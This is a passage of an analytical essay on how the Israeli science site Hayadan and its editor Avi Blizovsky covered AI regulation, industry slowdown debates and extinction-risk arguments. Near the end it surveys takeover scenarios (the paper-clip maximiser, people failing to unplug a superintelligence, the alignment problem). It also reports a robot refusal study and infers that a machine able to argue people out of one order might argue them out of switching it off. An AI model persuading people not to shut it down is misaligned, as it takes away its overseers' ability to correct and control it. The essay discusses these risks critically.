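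Without it, the Knesset paper remains the site's main known account of American AI policy, and it covers events only up to the spring of 2023. The closest the paper comes to discussing the summits is its mention of Altman's suggestion of an intergovernmental organisation.

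## Does Hayadan take a side on regulating AI?

Avi Blizovsky, Hayadan's editor, favours public oversight of AI, but no known article commits him or the site to a particular law. His own articles are the best evidence of his opinions. A headline or standfirst may show what an editor thought of someone else's article, or only what he thought would attract readers. The choice of articles is the weakest evidence, because editors publish arguments they disagree with and often use whatever is easily available.

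### Blizovsky and Lepore's "artificial state"

Blizovsky's clearest statement is his October 2026 article on Jill Lepore's book, *The Rise and Fall of the Artificial State*. He opens with his own question of whether people are developing tools to help them make decisions or gradually handing the authority to decide to systems they cannot supervise.

He then sets out Lepore's argument that authority in a liberal democracy comes from the citizens, while in what she calls the artificial state, machines and algorithms increasingly influence the decisions that shape people's lives. She thinks this state is unfinished but that some of its foundations already exist. She also sees similarities between the political visions of some Silicon Valley thinkers and the technocracy movement of the 1930s, whose North American members wanted to replace democratic institutions with scientific management.

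Blizovsky, however, separates entrepreneurs' political ideas from their technical achievements, and writes that building advanced AI is not in itself a sign of wanting to abolish democracy. In his view, the problem begins when people use technical success to justify giving political authority to those who hold the technology. The distinction is fair, but a company can also gain influence without anyone making that argument, if a government comes to depend on its software. Blizovsky does warn that power can shift gradually, sometimes without real public debate. He gives this warning right after summarizing an interview with Lepore and doesn't attribute it, so it may be partly hers.

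Blizovsky is careful with evidence. He reports that International IDEA, an organisation that studies democracy, has warned about deepfakes and targeted messages to voters, but he adds that such manipulation does not already decide every election and that its effects are hard to measure. He also cites a 2025 study of 319 knowledge workers by researchers at Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon University. Workers with more trust in AI reported less critical thinking, but Blizovsky points out that a correlation between self-reports cannot prove that AI harms people's ability to think.

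Lepore strongly objects to encouraging students to write with AI when an assignment is meant to develop independent thought, and the study is cited in support. She does not reject AI altogether, and used NotebookLM, an AI research tool, to navigate an archival file of thousands of pages.

Blizovsky proposes transparency about the use of AI, independent audits, a right to appeal automated decisions, and public oversight of how the government uses AI. He concedes that these would not solve everything, since even developers cannot always explain what their systems produce. He considers this a reason to keep human control over decisions with serious consequences. He also expects AI to keep developing and sees good reasons to hope for its progress.

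He names no law or regulator and does not say whether his remedies should be binding. Supporters of horizontal legislation like the EU's and supporters of Israel's sectoral regulation could both agree with him. His call for oversight of government use of AI comes closest to criticising Israeli policy, since the Israel Democracy Institute had criticised the 2022 draft policy for ignoring that subject. Hayadan's readers could have learned of the institute's criticism from the Knesset paper.

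### Reporting on the slowdown dispute

Hebrew-language searches for more of Blizovsky's opinion articles on AI oversight found two related pieces from the same autumn, both mostly about other people's views. In his September article on the AI race, Blizovsky reported that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wanted to deliberately slow the growth of AI capabilities, and that Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta replied that any company could slow down when necessary without waiting for an industry agreement.

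Blizovsky cautioned that it would be misleading to say that industry leaders wanted to stop AI, because the argument was about pace. The Associated Press report on the dispute, *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (Huamani, 2026), supports him. It describes Amodei's plan as involving outside evaluators, government regulation and international coordination. Blizovsky's standfirst leaves out part of Zuckerberg's position. *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that he also argued that competition and market forces would push companies to make their models safe.

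The same standfirst describes the underlying problem as balancing risks that are still hard to quantify against the "enormous" economic price of slowing down. This wording slightly favours opponents of a slowdown, because Blizovsky presents only the risks as uncertain when the cost of a coordinated slowdown is also hard to quantify.

The other piece is an interview with Moshe Vardi, an Israeli computer scientist at Rice University in Texas. Vardi expects AI to have a much greater effect than the internet, but fears that companies are investing more than their revenues can justify and that the bubble will burst. Blizovsky presents this as Vardi's forecast and mentions that Vardi does not claim to be a business expert. He also reports Vardi's account that Americans from different political camps oppose data centres near their homes. The criticism of the industry is Vardi's, although Blizovsky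 chose to include it.

### "At best amateurish"

The strongest opinion in Hayadan's known 2023 coverage is that AI regulation is "at best amateurish." Hayadan attributes this view to the Knesset's researchers in the standfirst to the second half of the Knesset paper. In the English edition, the standfirst also includes a call for new regulations and an adequate budget for them.

Goldschmidt's original document contains neither the verdict nor the demand. He describes the EU's draft law as comprehensive and contrasts the EU's active approach with that of the United States, which is hard to reconcile with a dismissal of all regulation. The closest passages report other people's criticisms. For example, the Israel Democracy Institute objected to the government's reliance on soft regulation, and an expert committee found that Israel lacked a government strategy and suitable computing infrastructure.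 An editor may have combined these complaints into one verdict and attributed it to the researchers who had reported them.

The Hebrew adjective could be milder than the machine translation, "amateurish", but a translation error is unlikely to account for the whole claim.

The standfirst therefore misrepresents Goldschmidt, though its writer seems to have wanted more regulation and more money for it. Blizovsky, the editor and the person named on the listing, is the most likely writer, but nothing confirms this. The writer may also have misread the document or exaggerated for effect, so this one sentence is weak evidence of an editorial line.

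### Cristianini on extinction

In 2023 Hayadan published two articles in which Nello Cristianini argued that people should deal with specific, likely harms before vague warnings of extinction. The first responded to a 22-word statement on the Center for AI Safety's website, in which well-known researchers urged the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

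In *If we are going to label artificial intelligence as a cause*, Cristianini supported reducing any risk but objected that the signatories had not explained how extinction would happen. He made a similar complaint about the earlier petition for a six-month pause. Senators had asked Altman twice for his worst-case scenario, and Cristianini found his answer just as unspecific.

The Center for AI Safety listed eight broad categories of risk. Cristianini could see how AI weapons might threaten humanity, although he noted that chemical weapons, apparently the centre's main concern, were already illegal. He did not see how the other dangers, however terrible, would lead to extinction, and placed the burden of explaining this on the people who claimed it. A general sense of alarm, he argued, leaves people with no action to take. (Hayadan's English edition lists "humans eventually being able to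 govern themselves" among the dangers, presumably the opposite of what he wrote.)

In his second article, on the EU's draft law, Cristianini applied the argument to legislation. He wrote that if risk means "expected damage", it is better to concentrate on scenarios that are both harmful and plausible, and that an asteroid collision should not take precedence over the effects of pollution. He praised the draft for dealing with specific dangers, so his doubts about extinction were part of a case for regulating AI.

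His definition of risk also supports the best reply to him. Expected damage is the probability of a harm multiplied by its severity, so an unlikely harm can be the greater risk, and deserve priority, if it is severe enough. For example, if one danger were certain to kill 10,000 people and another had a one in 10,000 chance of killing all eight billion, the expected deaths would be 10,000 from the first and 800,000 from the second. Extinction would also be permanent, whereas a bank can correct discriminatory mortgage software and compensate its victims.

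Even the asteroid comparison supports Cristianini's argument less than it seems to, because governments can prepare for asteroids without neglecting pollution. They pay astronomers to look for dangerous asteroids, and in 2022 NASA crashed a spacecraft into an asteroid to test whether the impact could change its course.

Cristianini could answer that nobody knows the probability of extinction from AI. If it were one in ten billion, the same calculation would give less than one expected death, so the result depends on a number that people are largely guessing. His request for a concrete scenario is therefore reasonable. But the lack of such a scenario makes the probability hard to estimate, not necessarily low.

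His complaint that the warnings lead to no action is weaker than it was in 2023. Amodei's 2026 plan, as Huamani describes it, would give outside evaluators offices, access badges and company laptops at the leading AI companies so they could monitor safety practices from the inside. Anthropic and OpenAI have committed to this. Evaluators can do this work without an agreed account of how extinction would happen, and a government could require it while also regulating mortgage software. The final EU AI Act already combines rules for specific uses with stricter duties for general-purpose models that pose systemic risks.

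Some of Hayadan's readers challenged Cristianini at the time. One commenter under the first article described a lone terrorist using a language model to develop a biological weapon. Another wrote that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, had already given detailed explanations. A third worried instead that hysteria would hold back AI and the medical advances it could bring.

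### Earlier sceptics

Hayadan published scepticism about an AI catastrophe well before 2023. In *Does artificial intelligence endanger humanity?*, Shermer (2017) described the case for such a catastrophe before rejecting it. He cited Yudkowsky's argument that a brain running a million times faster than a human one would do a year's thinking in 31 seconds, leaving people too little time to react. He also described the philosopher Nick Bostrom's scenario of an AI designed to make paper clips that uses up every available atom, including those in human bodies.

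Michael Shermer, the publisher of *Skeptic* magazine, gave four reasons to doubt that AI will cause a disaster. The first came from the engineer Alan Winfield, who pointed out that five things would have to happen in sequence: people build an AI equal to a human, it comes to understand itself fully, it improves itself into a superintelligence, it starts consuming resources, and people fail to unplug it. The risk isn't necessarily small, though, because it depends on how likely each step is. If each had a 90% chance of following the one before, the chance of all five would be 59%, compared with one in 100,000 if each had a 10% chance.

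Shermer's second reason, that AI was developing slowly enough for people to build in brakes, now looks weak. By September 2026, Blizovsky reported, some leaders of the top AI companies were warning that their models might be improving too fast.

Shermer's other two reasons concern motives. He cited the psychologist Steven Pinker's view that doomsday scenarios project the psychology of "alpha males" onto machines, and argued that an AI that wanted something would need feelings and so would respond to punishment. Neither point rebuts Bostrom's paper-clip example, in which the machine has no desire to dominate anyone and needs only a goal and the means to pursue it. Shermer also noted that no prediction of an apocalypse had ever come true, but if one had, nobody would have survived to record it.

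A *Scientific American* article by a robotics research team also treated human error and malice as greater dangers than superintelligence. In Hayadan's *It's not rebellious machines that should worry us*, the team describes programming a 58-centimetre robot to check an order before obeying it. The robot checks whether it knows how to carry out the order, can do so now, and is obliged to by its role, and whether obeying would cause harm or break a norm. It refused to walk off a table until a person promised to catch it.

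The team then tested how people react to a refusal. When the robot pleaded with 23 participants not to make it knock down a tower it had built, 12 of them let the tower stand. In the group whose robot obeyed without protest, everyone had it knock the tower down. The researchers wanted robots to refuse harmful orders. But their result complicates Shermer's reassurance, which depends partly on people being willing to switch a machine off, because a machine that can talk people out of one order might also talk them out of switching it off.

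Blizovsky himself translated another sceptical article, *Worried about artificial intelligence taking over the world?*, by Vasilaki, a professor of computer science and neuroscience at the University of Sheffield. Her answer to whether people should fear AI is a plain "no". The World Economic Forum also published the English text, as *You should be more scared of a toddler than AI. Here's why* (2018). Hayadan kept her disclosure that her funders included Google DeepMind. Translating an article takes more effort than reposting one, but it does not mean that the translator agrees with it.

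### The more worried side

Hayadan has also published arguments for greater concern, most directly in a column by the futurist Roey Tzezana on 20 September 2026. Tzezana quotes Amodei as saying that investing in safety is no longer enough, and that companies must limit the pace of progress so that work on preventing risks has time to develop. This partly answers Cristianini, because it is a reason to act before anyone can describe a disaster in detail.

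The column's headline translates as "The movement to stop artificial intelligence is gaining momentum". Four days earlier, Blizovsky had called that kind of description misleading. The title in the page's metadata refers to slowing the race, and Tzezana soon qualifies the idea of stopping AI by adding "or at least" delaying progress. An editorial note presents the column as his interpretation and links to Blizovsky's article. Hayadan was evidently willing to publish a columnist whose emphasis differed from its editor's.

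Goldschmidt's paper could have given readers some of this side in 2023. In the paragraph on the alignment problem, which is missing from Hayadan's English edition, he explained the concern that powerful AI systems might pursue their assigned goals in inventive ways that harm humanity. He added that systems become harder to supervise as they get faster and more autonomous.

The sceptical articles date from about 2017 to 2023, and Tzezana's column is from 2026. Blizovsky may have become more worried in between, but the public debate also changed. He wrote in September that calls for a slowdown, which had once come mainly from researchers, civil society groups and specialists in long-term risks, were now coming from company heads too. The site's suppliers also influenced which articles it ran. Shermer's came through *Scientific American Israel* and Cristianini's from The Conversation. A handful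 of articles from an archive of more than 25,000 is too few to tell these explanations apart.
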